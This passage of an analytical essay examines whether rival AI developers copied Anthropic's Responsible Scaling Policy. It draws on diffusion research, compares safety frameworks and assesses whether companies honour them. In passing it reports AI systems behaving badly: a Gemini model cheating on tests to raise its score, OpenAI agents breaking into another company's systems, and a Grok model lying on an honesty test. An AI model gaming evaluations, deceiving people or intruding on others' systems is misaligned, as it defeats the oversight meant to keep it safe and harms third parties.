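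*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from a shared environment, in which connected people behave alike because the same things happen to them. Two developers might both publish a system card because they hired similar people, or because they answer to the same regulator. A researcher who measured the regulator's demands would still have to account for the similarity between the two staffs.

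Measuring more traits helps, but it isn't always enough. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues of how an online service spread among users of an instant messaging system. Aral and colleagues matched a very large number of users on 46 characteristics, but still couldn't rule out an unmeasured trait that affected both people's choice of friends and their interest in the service.

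Knowing the direction of a relationship doesn't solve the problem either. Some researchers had argued that if influence is real, a named friend's behaviour should predict the namer's later behaviour better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who each named one friend and had no influence on one another. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend still appeared to have the larger effect.

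Copying can also look like independent responses. In another simulation, people of two types began with random choices, then copied their acquaintances, who were mostly of their own type. After 3,000 steps, one choice had become associated with one type, although a person's type had no direct effect on the choice. Similarly, a researcher who found that companies with large security teams run more bug bounties might conclude that the teams led to the bounties, when the companies had copied others like themselves.

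Shalizi and Thomas concluded that, for now, knowledge of the subject has to settle whether hidden similarity is a problem. Statistical technique alone can't.

### Doctors and tetracycline

In the 1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they asked for advice. The researchers used prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), they interpreted the pattern as contagion between doctors, and the study became a standard example of how innovations spread through personal contact.

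Van den Bulte and Lilien argued in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001) that these doctors had little need to copy each other. Tetracycline was chemically similar to existing antibiotics, cost patients the same and had fewer side effects. Doctors could quickly see whether it worked. Lederle also promoted it heavily, with journal advertisements, sales visits and a budget for 105 mailings to every US doctor in the first year.

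The doctors' own accounts were mixed. Of 87 who had adopted tetracycline, 52% said they first heard about it from a sales representative and 10% from a colleague. But 28% named a colleague as their final source of information, and 5% named a sales representative. Drug companies may have told doctors about the drug, and colleagues may then have reassured them.

Van den Bulte and Lilien analysed 121 of the doctors over 17 monthly periods. By the end, 105 had adopted. They estimated how a doctor's odds of adopting in each period depended on the season, on his experience, hospital position, attitude to science and number of journals, and on whether doctors he was connected to had already adopted. They then added a measure of drug-company marketing, based on advertising pages in three medical magazines, and estimated that about a quarter of the effect of past advertising wore off each month.

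They tested two types of connection. One was direct contact, and the other was having similar contacts, which might make two doctors compete for status. They measured each with their own figures and with those of the sociologist Ronald Burt. The table compares a doctor whose connections had all adopted with one whose connections had yet to adopt. A value of 2 means the first doctor's odds of adopting were twice as high.

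| Type of connection | Without marketing in the model | With marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact, own measure | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Direct contact, Burt's measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Similar contacts, own measure | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Similar contacts, Burt's measure | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All four effects were statistically significant when the analysis left out marketing, though the first was only weakly so, and none was significant once marketing was included. The effect of Lederle's advertising was significant in all four versions, though only weakly in one.

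This reanalysis removed the evidence for contagion, but it didn't prove that doctors ignored each other. The figure of 1.7 would be a substantial effect if real. Advertising and adoption by colleagues rose together, so the model could not clearly separate their effects. It also didn't distinguish hearing about the drug from deciding to use it, so it may have missed a modest effect of colleagues on that decision.

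An earlier analysis by Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny also found no significant effect of contacts, which makes the result more convincing. In effect, they compared each doctor only with other doctors in the same month, removing the influence of anything that changed for everyone at once, including advertising.

Coleman and his colleagues' project began as research for Pfizer on whether to keep advertising a drug in a medical journal, yet their questionnaire asked about specific company newsletters and one leading journal, not about ordinary journal advertising. Researchers on AI companies could make a similar mistake if they collected every published policy but ignored what governments and large customers had asked for.

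Later researchers did find contagion with better data. Iyengar and colleagues (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found it after controlling for marketing and many other possible causes. Its strength depended partly on how much the earlier adopters used the product. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports a similar result for doctors in Manhattan, with controls for individual salespeople and local conditions. Researchers who carefully measure outside pressure therefore sometimes still find contagion.

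### A model of the adoption rate

We could try the same approach on AI companies. The adoption rate is the chance, p, that a company that has not yet adopted a practice will do so in a given month. A simple model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × risk + c × pressure + d × peers

"Risk" is the danger from the company's own models, "pressure" is what governments, customers and others demand, and "peers" is the share of the company's peers that had adopted the practice by the previous month. The term a sets the rate when these three variables are zero. The value of d should be zero if companies only respond separately and positive if they imitate each other.

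Suppose a company would have a 2% chance of adopting a practice each month if there were no risk, no outside pressure and no peers that had adopted it. Later, half its peers have adopted it and outside pressure is at 0.5, half its maximum. The monthly chance rises to about 5.3% whether c is 0 and d is 2, or c is 2 and d is 0. If pressure and peer adoption had always risen together, both versions would fit the adoption dates equally well.

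Data on more companies would do little to separate imitation from convergent response, since in any month the companies all face much the same pressure and have much the same peers. Data from a period when pressure and peer adoption didn't rise and fall together would help more. The months after the February 2025 deadline for frameworks were probably such a period, because the pressure eased but the earlier adopters remained. But we can't estimate the size of an effect with any confidence from a single event.

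With so few companies, it is also hard to tell whether ties to an early adopter affect adoption. Suppose that six of twelve developers have close ties to an early adopter. Within a year, four of those six adopt the practice, compared with two of the other six. If ties made no difference and the six adoptions fell at random, there would still be a 28% chance that at least four of the adopters had close ties. With 120 companies and the same proportions, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

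That comparison involves only one possible cause. The full model has three, plus a starting rate, and only eleven companies published frameworks after Anthropic. Van den Bulte and Lilien had 105 adoptions and still struggled to separate two causes that rose together. Risk is also hard to measure because developers compare their models' danger with different baselines. Fitting the model to twelve companies could produce precise-looking numbers, but a different guess about one company's risk might reverse them.

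### Looking for signs of copying

Historians trying to tell imitation from convergent response usually have only one case, so they look for details that one explanation accounts for much better than the other. Manski lists three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments, people's explanations of their behaviour, and the behaviour itself. Nobody can randomly assign rivals to AI companies, so most of the evidence has to come from the companies' explanations and the details of what they did.

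**Arbitrary features and errors.** Two developers can easily reach the same sensible choice independently, but a shared mistake or arbitrary detail suggests that one copied the other. For example, AI21 Labs probably copied OpenAI when it chose 345 million parameters, since nothing about the technology required that number and OpenAI had mistakenly given it as the size of the medium version of GPT-2. However, a shared feature doesn't always show who copied whom, as with the phrase about "effective scaling" in both Magic's and Anthropic's policies.

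Public statements, such as Sam Altman's pledge to match Dario Amodei on embedded evaluators, can be evidence of imitation, but a company may exaggerate a rival's influence to seem cooperative or deny it to seem original. Emails, meeting notes and early drafts are better evidence because staff wrote them for each other, though they seldom become public.

A company can't copy a practice it has never encountered, directly or through others, so one test for imitation is whether the company knew of the practice before adopting it. Anthropologists have used this reasoning to argue that distant peoples with no known contact developed similar customs separately. The test rarely rules out imitation among AI companies, because they read each other's announcements. It is more useful for unpublished details, such as an internal testing procedure that appears at a second company soon after an employee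 of the first moves there.

If a company started work on a practice before the rival it supposedly copied had introduced it, the rival's example can't explain why the company started. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber before Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, so that release can't explain why the programme began, though it may have affected it later. Companies also hear about rivals' plans through staff and advisers, so the date a company first heard about a practice matters more than the date it was published.

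A company that adopts a practice without facing the shared pressure may be imitating others. Magic, for example, published its framework before it joined the Seoul commitments, so its own promise can't explain why it published. But it may have been responding to something else, such as METR's advice or the expectation of future laws. The test can mistake a response to a pressure we haven't identified for imitation, as the tetracycline research showed.

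### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to combine these signs. Suppose that we begin by thinking it equally likely that a company imitated an early adopter or responded separately. We then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under either explanation. The numbers here are invented:

| Evidence | Chance if it imitated | Chance if it responded separately | Updated probability of imitation |
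|---|---|---|---|
| Published soon after the early adopter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lists the same threats | 0.8 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Copies an arbitrary feature | 0.3 | 0.03 | 94% |

The starting odds of imitation are 1 to 1. Quick timing multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and the shared list of threats by about 1.14 (0.8 ÷ 0.7), which gives odds of about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The list barely changes the odds because it is nearly as likely under either explanation. The arbitrary feature multiplies the odds by ten because hardly anyone except an imitator would include it, even though most imitators wouldn't copy it.

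If the company hadn't copied the feature, the probability would have fallen only from 63% to 55%, because imitators often change the details. A lack of suspicious similarities in a document is therefore weak evidence that its writers worked independently.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.03. If both companies might have used the same template, and the chance of a match without imitation were therefore 0.15, the final probability would be 77%, not 94%. Searching for matches can cause a similar error. If a researcher compared twenty independent features, each with a 3% chance of matching by accident, she would have a 46% chance of finding at least one match even if nobody had copied. She should choose which features to compare before reading the documents, or at least report how many she checked.

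Multiplying the odds also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent once we know whether the company imitated. Galton's problem applies to phrases as it does to cultures, so two unusual phrases from the same template should count roughly as one piece of evidence.

A copied feature is much better evidence that a company imitated the form of another company's policy than that it imitated the decision to have one. A company that had already decided to publish a policy might still borrow a sentence or two.

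## Would rivals have adopted frontier safety frameworks anyway?

Frontier safety frameworks are a good case for these tests because Anthropic has said publicly that its rivals followed its example. When it introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". It cited OpenAI and Google DeepMind's adoption of broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" as evidence. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, wrote that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP.

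Anthropic has an interest in claiming that its policy influenced other companies. In the 2025 version, it called its approach "exportable" and hoped it would be a prototype for them. It claimed success in the announcement that dropped its commitment to pause, when it had good reason to show that the policy had been worth having. But it also admitted there that some of its hopes had failed, including that its capability thresholds would build agreement about risks, which makes its claim of success somewhat more credible. Williams and Freund have no AI models to sell, but they mentioned the policy's influence in passing and gave no evidence for it.

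### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained their frameworks

OpenAI mostly credited its own earlier promises for its safety framework. On 26 October 2023, in an update for the British summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI (2023) presented the framework it was developing as progress on its White House commitments from that July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives the same explanation, and also recognises other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic was the only company that had published one by then, but OpenAI linked to METR's page on the subject and didn't name Anthropic.

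OpenAI may not have wanted to advertise a competitor, or it may have thought METR's page was a better introduction. Either way, it knew about the approach before it published its framework. Its promises to the White House can't fully explain the framework, because they covered tests and reports but not thresholds that trigger safeguards.

Google DeepMind was more open about its sources. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the framework built on the company's own research into testing and followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for the approach. A footnote in the *Frontier Safety Framework* itself cites four documents on this approach: the British guide, METR's page, Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's framework. The company also thanked METR for contributing expertise.

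By February 2025, Google DeepMind had changed the label. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists much the same core components, but presents them as part of "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", a name not tied to any particular developer.

### Shared ideas before September 2023

Much of the approach was in print four months before the RSP. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test models regularly for dangerous capabilities during training, and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. They also wanted the results to guide decisions about release and security, and urged frontier developers to "craft internal policies" for responding to them.

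The paper had 21 authors. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Another was Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team is now METR. The team had tested both GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, and Christiano later helped shape METR's guidance. The group thanked participants in a February 2023 workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities, which Jade Leung of OpenAI had helped to organise. People at all three companies were therefore already working on the same problem, sometimes together.

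Eight of the ten Google DeepMind authors later appeared in the credits of the company's framework. Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar helped develop it, and Allan Dafoe helped lead the project.

Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GovAI also worked together on *Frontier AI regulation*, in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it and use the results when deciding how to deploy it. GovAI researchers helped write both papers, so they had some reason to credit the shared sources rather than Anthropic. This makes Williams and Freund's statement a little more persuasive.

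The May 2023 paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyberattacks to political strategy, but it didn't divide them into levels and attach safeguards to each level in advance, as a frontier safety framework does. Knowing the idea was also not enough to make a company act quickly. Google DeepMind employed nearly half of the paper's authors, yet it published its framework a year later, after two of its rivals had published theirs.

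### Comparing the documents

If OpenAI or Google DeepMind copied Anthropic, their frameworks might share details with the RSP that the earlier paper lacks. The extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* make some of these easy to compare:

| | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
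| Size of a catastrophe | Tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Death or severe harm to many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| When to repeat tests | At regular intervals | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After more than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major breakthrough | After a sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
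| Safety buffer | None specified | Sixfold | No fixed size; OpenAI acts on forecasts | Sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |

The RSP and OpenAI's framework both use the figure "hundreds of billions of dollars," which is better evidence of a shared source than of copying. Shevlane and colleagues had already used that figure in a paper that people at both companies had worked on.

The testing schedules are stronger evidence of borrowing. All three companies use effective compute to decide when to test, which the May 2023 paper didn't suggest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also share the three-month interval, the sixfold buffer and the phrase "safety buffer". Three months is a fairly arbitrary choice, and Google DeepMind had clearly read Anthropic's RSP, which it cited.

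The sixfold buffer is weaker evidence that Google DeepMind copied Anthropic than it looks. Anthropic's buffer is larger than the interval between its tests, but Google DeepMind's equals its sixfold interval, so a model that just avoided triggering one test could reach the dangerous level by the next. Google DeepMind may simply have chosen an interval and then set the smallest buffer that covered it. METR, which advised the company, could also have suggested the schedule.

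OpenAI's wording suggests that it drew more on METR than on Anthropic. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced OpenAI's new Preparedness team, lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the threats the team would track, which was METR's term, not Anthropic's. The team would also write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests, protective actions and oversight, which are close to the components METR had recommended. OpenAI added ideas of its own, such as a public scorecard of each model's risk before and after safeguards.

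On this evidence, Google DeepMind probably borrowed some details from Anthropic, directly or through METR, and OpenAI borrowed mostly from METR. But both companies could have already decided to write a framework before they borrowed those details.

### How much sooner did companies publish?

By publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) first, Anthropic might have led rivals to publish sooner, write different frameworks or end up with stronger safeguards. The effect on timing is the easiest to quantify. Suppose that without the RSP, every company had waited for the Seoul deadline in February 2025. Anthropic's framework would have come 17 months later than it did, OpenAI's 14 months later and Google DeepMind's 9 months later. Across the three companies, published frameworks would have been in place for a combined 40 fewer months, 23 of them at the two rivals.

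The total depends heavily on what would have happened instead:

| Without the RSP | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | The nine other companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every company waits for the February 2025 deadline | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| OpenAI publishes three months later than it did, and Google DeepMind on the same date | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| There is no deadline, and every company waits for California's law in January 2026 | 28 | 25 | 20 | 99 | 172 |

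For simplicity, the table treats all nine other companies as having published in February 2025. Magic published seven months earlier, so if it would also have waited, the first and last totals would each be seven higher.

The first row probably gives Anthropic too much credit, because governments were giving companies reasons to publish before February 2025. OpenAI described its planned framework six days before the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul commitments, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at the summit. In 2025, Google DeepMind released its second version six days before the Paris summit, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out three days before it.

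Companies evidently like to have something to present at a summit. Google DeepMind had its own research and staff on the subject and a summit approaching, so it might well have published in May 2024 even if Anthropic had never written the RSP. OpenAI's December framework didn't coincide with a summit, but the company had announced the team and the plan in October, only 37 days after the RSP. That is enough time to write an announcement but rather short for creating a team and agreeing what it should do. Some of the work may have begun before the RSP, which would bring OpenAI's case closer to the second row.

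The third row assumes that governments wouldn't have set a deadline without Anthropic's example. Some evidence supports this. The British guide to good practice included a section on the approach five weeks after the RSP came out, and at Seoul OpenAI described the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". If there was a 40% chance that the deadline depended on the RSP, and companies would have waited for the deadline without the RSP, the expected gain is about 93 company-months (40 + 0.4 × 132, where 132 is eleven extra months for each of the twelve companies).

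But 40% may be too high for the RSP alone. If OpenAI had published the first framework in December 2023, officials would still have had an example five months before Seoul, and METR's page would still have existed. On the other hand, the California law drew on company frameworks, so without any early example, companies might have waited past January 2026. The law also doesn't bind every company in the table.

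Company-months also count from when a company published its framework, even if the safeguards came later. Google DeepMind aimed to have its framework in place by early 2025. If we count from then, we lose its nine months and the first row's total falls to 31. Anthropic didn't activate its level 3 safeguards until May 2025, three months after the deadline. Its earlier start may still have mattered, because it spent part of that time developing programs to block dangerous content. A company that first considered the problem in February 2025 would have had only three months to do the same work by May.

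### Did the RSP change what rivals promised?

The comparison of testing schedules suggests that Anthropic had some effect on the content of rivals' frameworks, at least at Google DeepMind. It is harder to show that Anthropic raised the final level of safety, because a rival can copy the structure of a framework but make weaker commitments.

Google DeepMind's first version promised less than Anthropic's policy in one important respect. Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready, while Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind also called its framework exploratory. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised it soon afterwards, and a summary below the post described it as less specific and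 less firm than other developers' plans. If the RSP had set a minimum that rivals felt they had to meet, Google DeepMind would probably have written something firmer.

Anthropic's best evidence on this question is its statement that some companies have built classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. Classifiers cost money to build and run, and a company can't adopt them merely on paper, as it could a written framework. But Anthropic didn't name the companies, and any developer whose model had developed dangerous biological capabilities would have had reason to build a classifier anyway.

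If Anthropic's example influenced its rivals, the effect on their level of safety could outlast the effect on when they adopted frameworks. By now the law would have required some companies to have a framework even if Anthropic hadn't gone first, so the head start is largely over. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the EU AI Act, and it keeps its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond its legal duties. Carefully comparing the two would show how much OpenAI still promises voluntarily. Leaving aside any influence on the law itself, those voluntary promises are the most that Anthropic's example could have added to the legal minimum at OpenAI.

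If the first RSP persuaded rivals to promise more, version 3.0 may also persuade them to promise less, as Williams and Freund worried.

### The case for each side, and how to settle it

The case for Anthropic's influence rests on the difference between proposing an idea and adopting it. In May 2023, researchers from several companies recommended internal policies, but none of those companies published one before the RSP. A research paper doesn't bind its writers' employers. Executives who publish a framework have to accept that they might delay a valuable model, and asking them to do so is easier when a competitor has already agreed to it. The RSP also gave METR and the British government a working example. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among the companies that answered its request for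 safety policies, which covered responsible capability scaling.

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that Anthropic was necessary. METR was promoting safety frameworks to the whole industry and had worked with OpenAI since before the release of GPT-4, and the British government was already interested. If Anthropic had waited, OpenAI would probably have published the first framework, governments would have cited that one, and the rest might have happened in much the same way a few months later.

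I think the sceptic is right that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have adopted frameworks anyway, since both had the staff and the ideas, and both were under political pressure to do so.

The case that Anthropic influenced its rivals' frameworks is stronger for their timing and some of their details, though OpenAI more likely adopted its framework a few months sooner than fourteen months sooner.

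Four facts that only insiders know would narrow this down:

- When OpenAI began planning its Preparedness team. If it started before 19 September 2023, the RSP can't explain why, though it may have sped up the work.
- Which developers METR was advising that summer. If a second company had already agreed to publish a framework, Anthropic's decision mattered mainly for who went first.
- Where Google DeepMind got its testing schedule. An early draft with the three-month interval, from before anyone there had read the RSP, would remove the best textual evidence of copying.
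- When British officials added responsible capability scaling to their guide. If it was in a draft from before the RSP, the later deadline probably didn't depend on Anthropic.

The British drafts could change the total most, because the nine companies that published later account for 99 of the 172 company-months in the table's last row.

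## Do developers do what they publish?

Publishing a framework early makes nobody safer unless the company follows it. If AI developers had internalized their safety practices, we would expect them to comply even when it took extra time or money, to feel no need to explain why, and to keep following the practices after the people who introduced them had left.

System cards and staged release are where developers come closest to doing what they publish. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.1 even though the safeguards had barely changed since GPT-5, which suggests that publishing had become routine. OpenAI still released DALL·E 2 in steps in 2022, after three of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement had left to found Anthropic. But a system card takes little work to produce, and a company can have commercial reasons to limit access. Frontier safety frameworks are a harder test, because following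 one can mean delaying a product.

### What the ratings measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

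The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most 20.8%.

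A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still be guarding its weights. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep their security private. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they don't make any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse.

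The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months can hardly explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven's practices were already closer to the commitments.

Stelling and colleagues looked only at the text of the twelve published frameworks. The gap they found between the median company (18%) and one that matched the best of its peers on every criterion (54%) varies a lot between the four parts of their assessment:

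| Part of risk management | Median company | Best of peers on every criterion | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them, so it matters most to whether a company follows its own policy. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. They can't easily blame the difficulty of the science, since banks and airlines have had auditors for decades.

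Under this method, a careless company that promises a lot will score better than a careful one that writes little down. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if it isn't set at a sensible level. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026 edition) comes closer to measuring what developers do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including which tests each company had run, its record with whistleblowers and its response to incidents. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

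The institute grades companies' frameworks separately from the risk assessments they have carried out. Anthropic got a B- for its framework and a C+ for its assessments, and no company's two grades were more than one step apart. This could mean that companies' conduct roughly matches their documents, or it could be because the same reviewers gave both grades and relied heavily on what companies had published or had reported in a survey that only five of the nine answered.

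Four of the eight companies that the institute also graded in the previous edition had fallen, and only Meta had risen. Some of the decline may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents at OpenAI.

Companies can also do more than their documents suggest. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Chinese developers for practices that domestic law requires, such as reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content, although few of these companies had published much about safety.

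Testing models directly avoids relying on documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a better score in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hidden instructions. These tests show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer ran the checks it promised or would have delayed a release if those checks had gone badly.

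### The holds on Astra

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented case of a framework changing a costly decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The new controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

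On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). OpenAI restarted that run ten days later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold.

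Customers bore some of the burden too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

The restrictions on Astra are better evidence of the framework's influence than the two-week pause, because OpenAI tied the restrictions to a specific requirement in the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the wider slowdown: the evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so it would have had reason to stop training even without a framework.

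OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra might be Critical. The rating brought delays and restrictions, which gave the company an incentive to decide otherwise, so the decision suggests that it took its threshold seriously. But calling a model dangerously capable is also a way of advertising it.

That November, Anthropic held back a model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, even though it had dropped its general commitment to pause in February. Its conduct may therefore have been more cautious than its policy required.

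### Disputed breaches

In other cases, critics say that companies released models in breach of their own policies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had investigated. Two are from February 2026 and one is from the previous August:

| Model | What the policy required | What happened | The company's answer |
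|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment if a model lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | xAI released it with a score of 71.9%, a week after publishing the policy | The model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model rated High for cybersecurity | OpenAI admitted that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
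| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | New tests after a material increase in performance | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google pointed to its earlier tests | It ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so those tests applied; Google later said it had also run additional ones |

The case against xAI is the strongest because its policy set a numerical limit and the model was well over it. Gallagher also argues that losing control of a model is a greater risk when the model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

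OpenAI's answer has a different weakness. The company said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so under its reading of the rule it could rarely be sure whether the safeguards were required. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

Google's case is the least certain. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used the model for a week before Google published its model card, though Google may still have tested it before the update.

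Each of the three companies argued that the rule didn't cover the model in question, much as OpenAI and Google had when they released models without system cards in 2025. None said it was free to ignore its policy, which suggests that the companies feel bound by their policies to some extent. But a company that had fully internalized a rule wouldn't need to find an exception to it so soon. Each company also decided for itself whether the rule applied, since no outside body could settle the dispute before the release.

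Gallagher criticizes the policy that Anthropic published to satisfy California's SB 53. This Frontier Compliance Framework came out shortly before the law took effect, and Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so on Gallagher's account the state can't enforce them. Gallagher gives no reply from Anthropic on this point. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's top score of 34% is for the promises in that policy.

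Even a binding promise would not be very expensive to break. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic would take in that amount in about 26 minutes at the annual revenue of nearly $20 billion that Gallagher cites.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often developers comply. The Midas Project looks for violations, and a test that a company quietly runs on schedule goes unreported.

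### Decoupling or learning?

The gap may reflect decoupling, in which a company publishes a policy to gain legitimacy and carries on much as before. Alternatively, a company may adopt a policy before it knows how to carry it out, then learn as it slowly builds the tests, safeguards and habits the policy requires.

Anthropic's level 3 safeguards fit the learning explanation well. The company described them in September 2023, when it had no model that needed them, and activated them 20 months later. OpenAI's record in 2026 at first seems to fit it too. In February the company interpreted its framework in a way that let it avoid a safeguard, and in August it accepted a requirement that slowed its most important model.

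But the attack on Hugging Face came between those two decisions and brought OpenAI much unwelcome attention. A company that cared only about legitimacy would also follow its policy more closely while people were watching. To separate the explanations, we would need to know what OpenAI does when a rule is burdensome and nobody outside would notice a breach. Embedded evaluators might be able to find out, if the companies let them see enough and allow them to publish what they find.

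Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment in public and lost some credibility by doing so. Decoupling, which means keeping a rule on paper while quietly ignoring it, is a poor description of this. Rewriting the rule publicly is more honest, but it may not be safer, because a company can always stay in compliance by changing its policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient.

### Drifting while following the rules

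*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, although their managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

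Nobody involved had to be cynical, which makes this different from publishing a policy for show. The managers sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift and find signs of each among AI developers:

- **Pressure to produce:** competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance:** each release that goes well seems to prove that the tests were good enough.
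- **Structural secrecy:** what a safety team knows may not reach the people who decide on a release.
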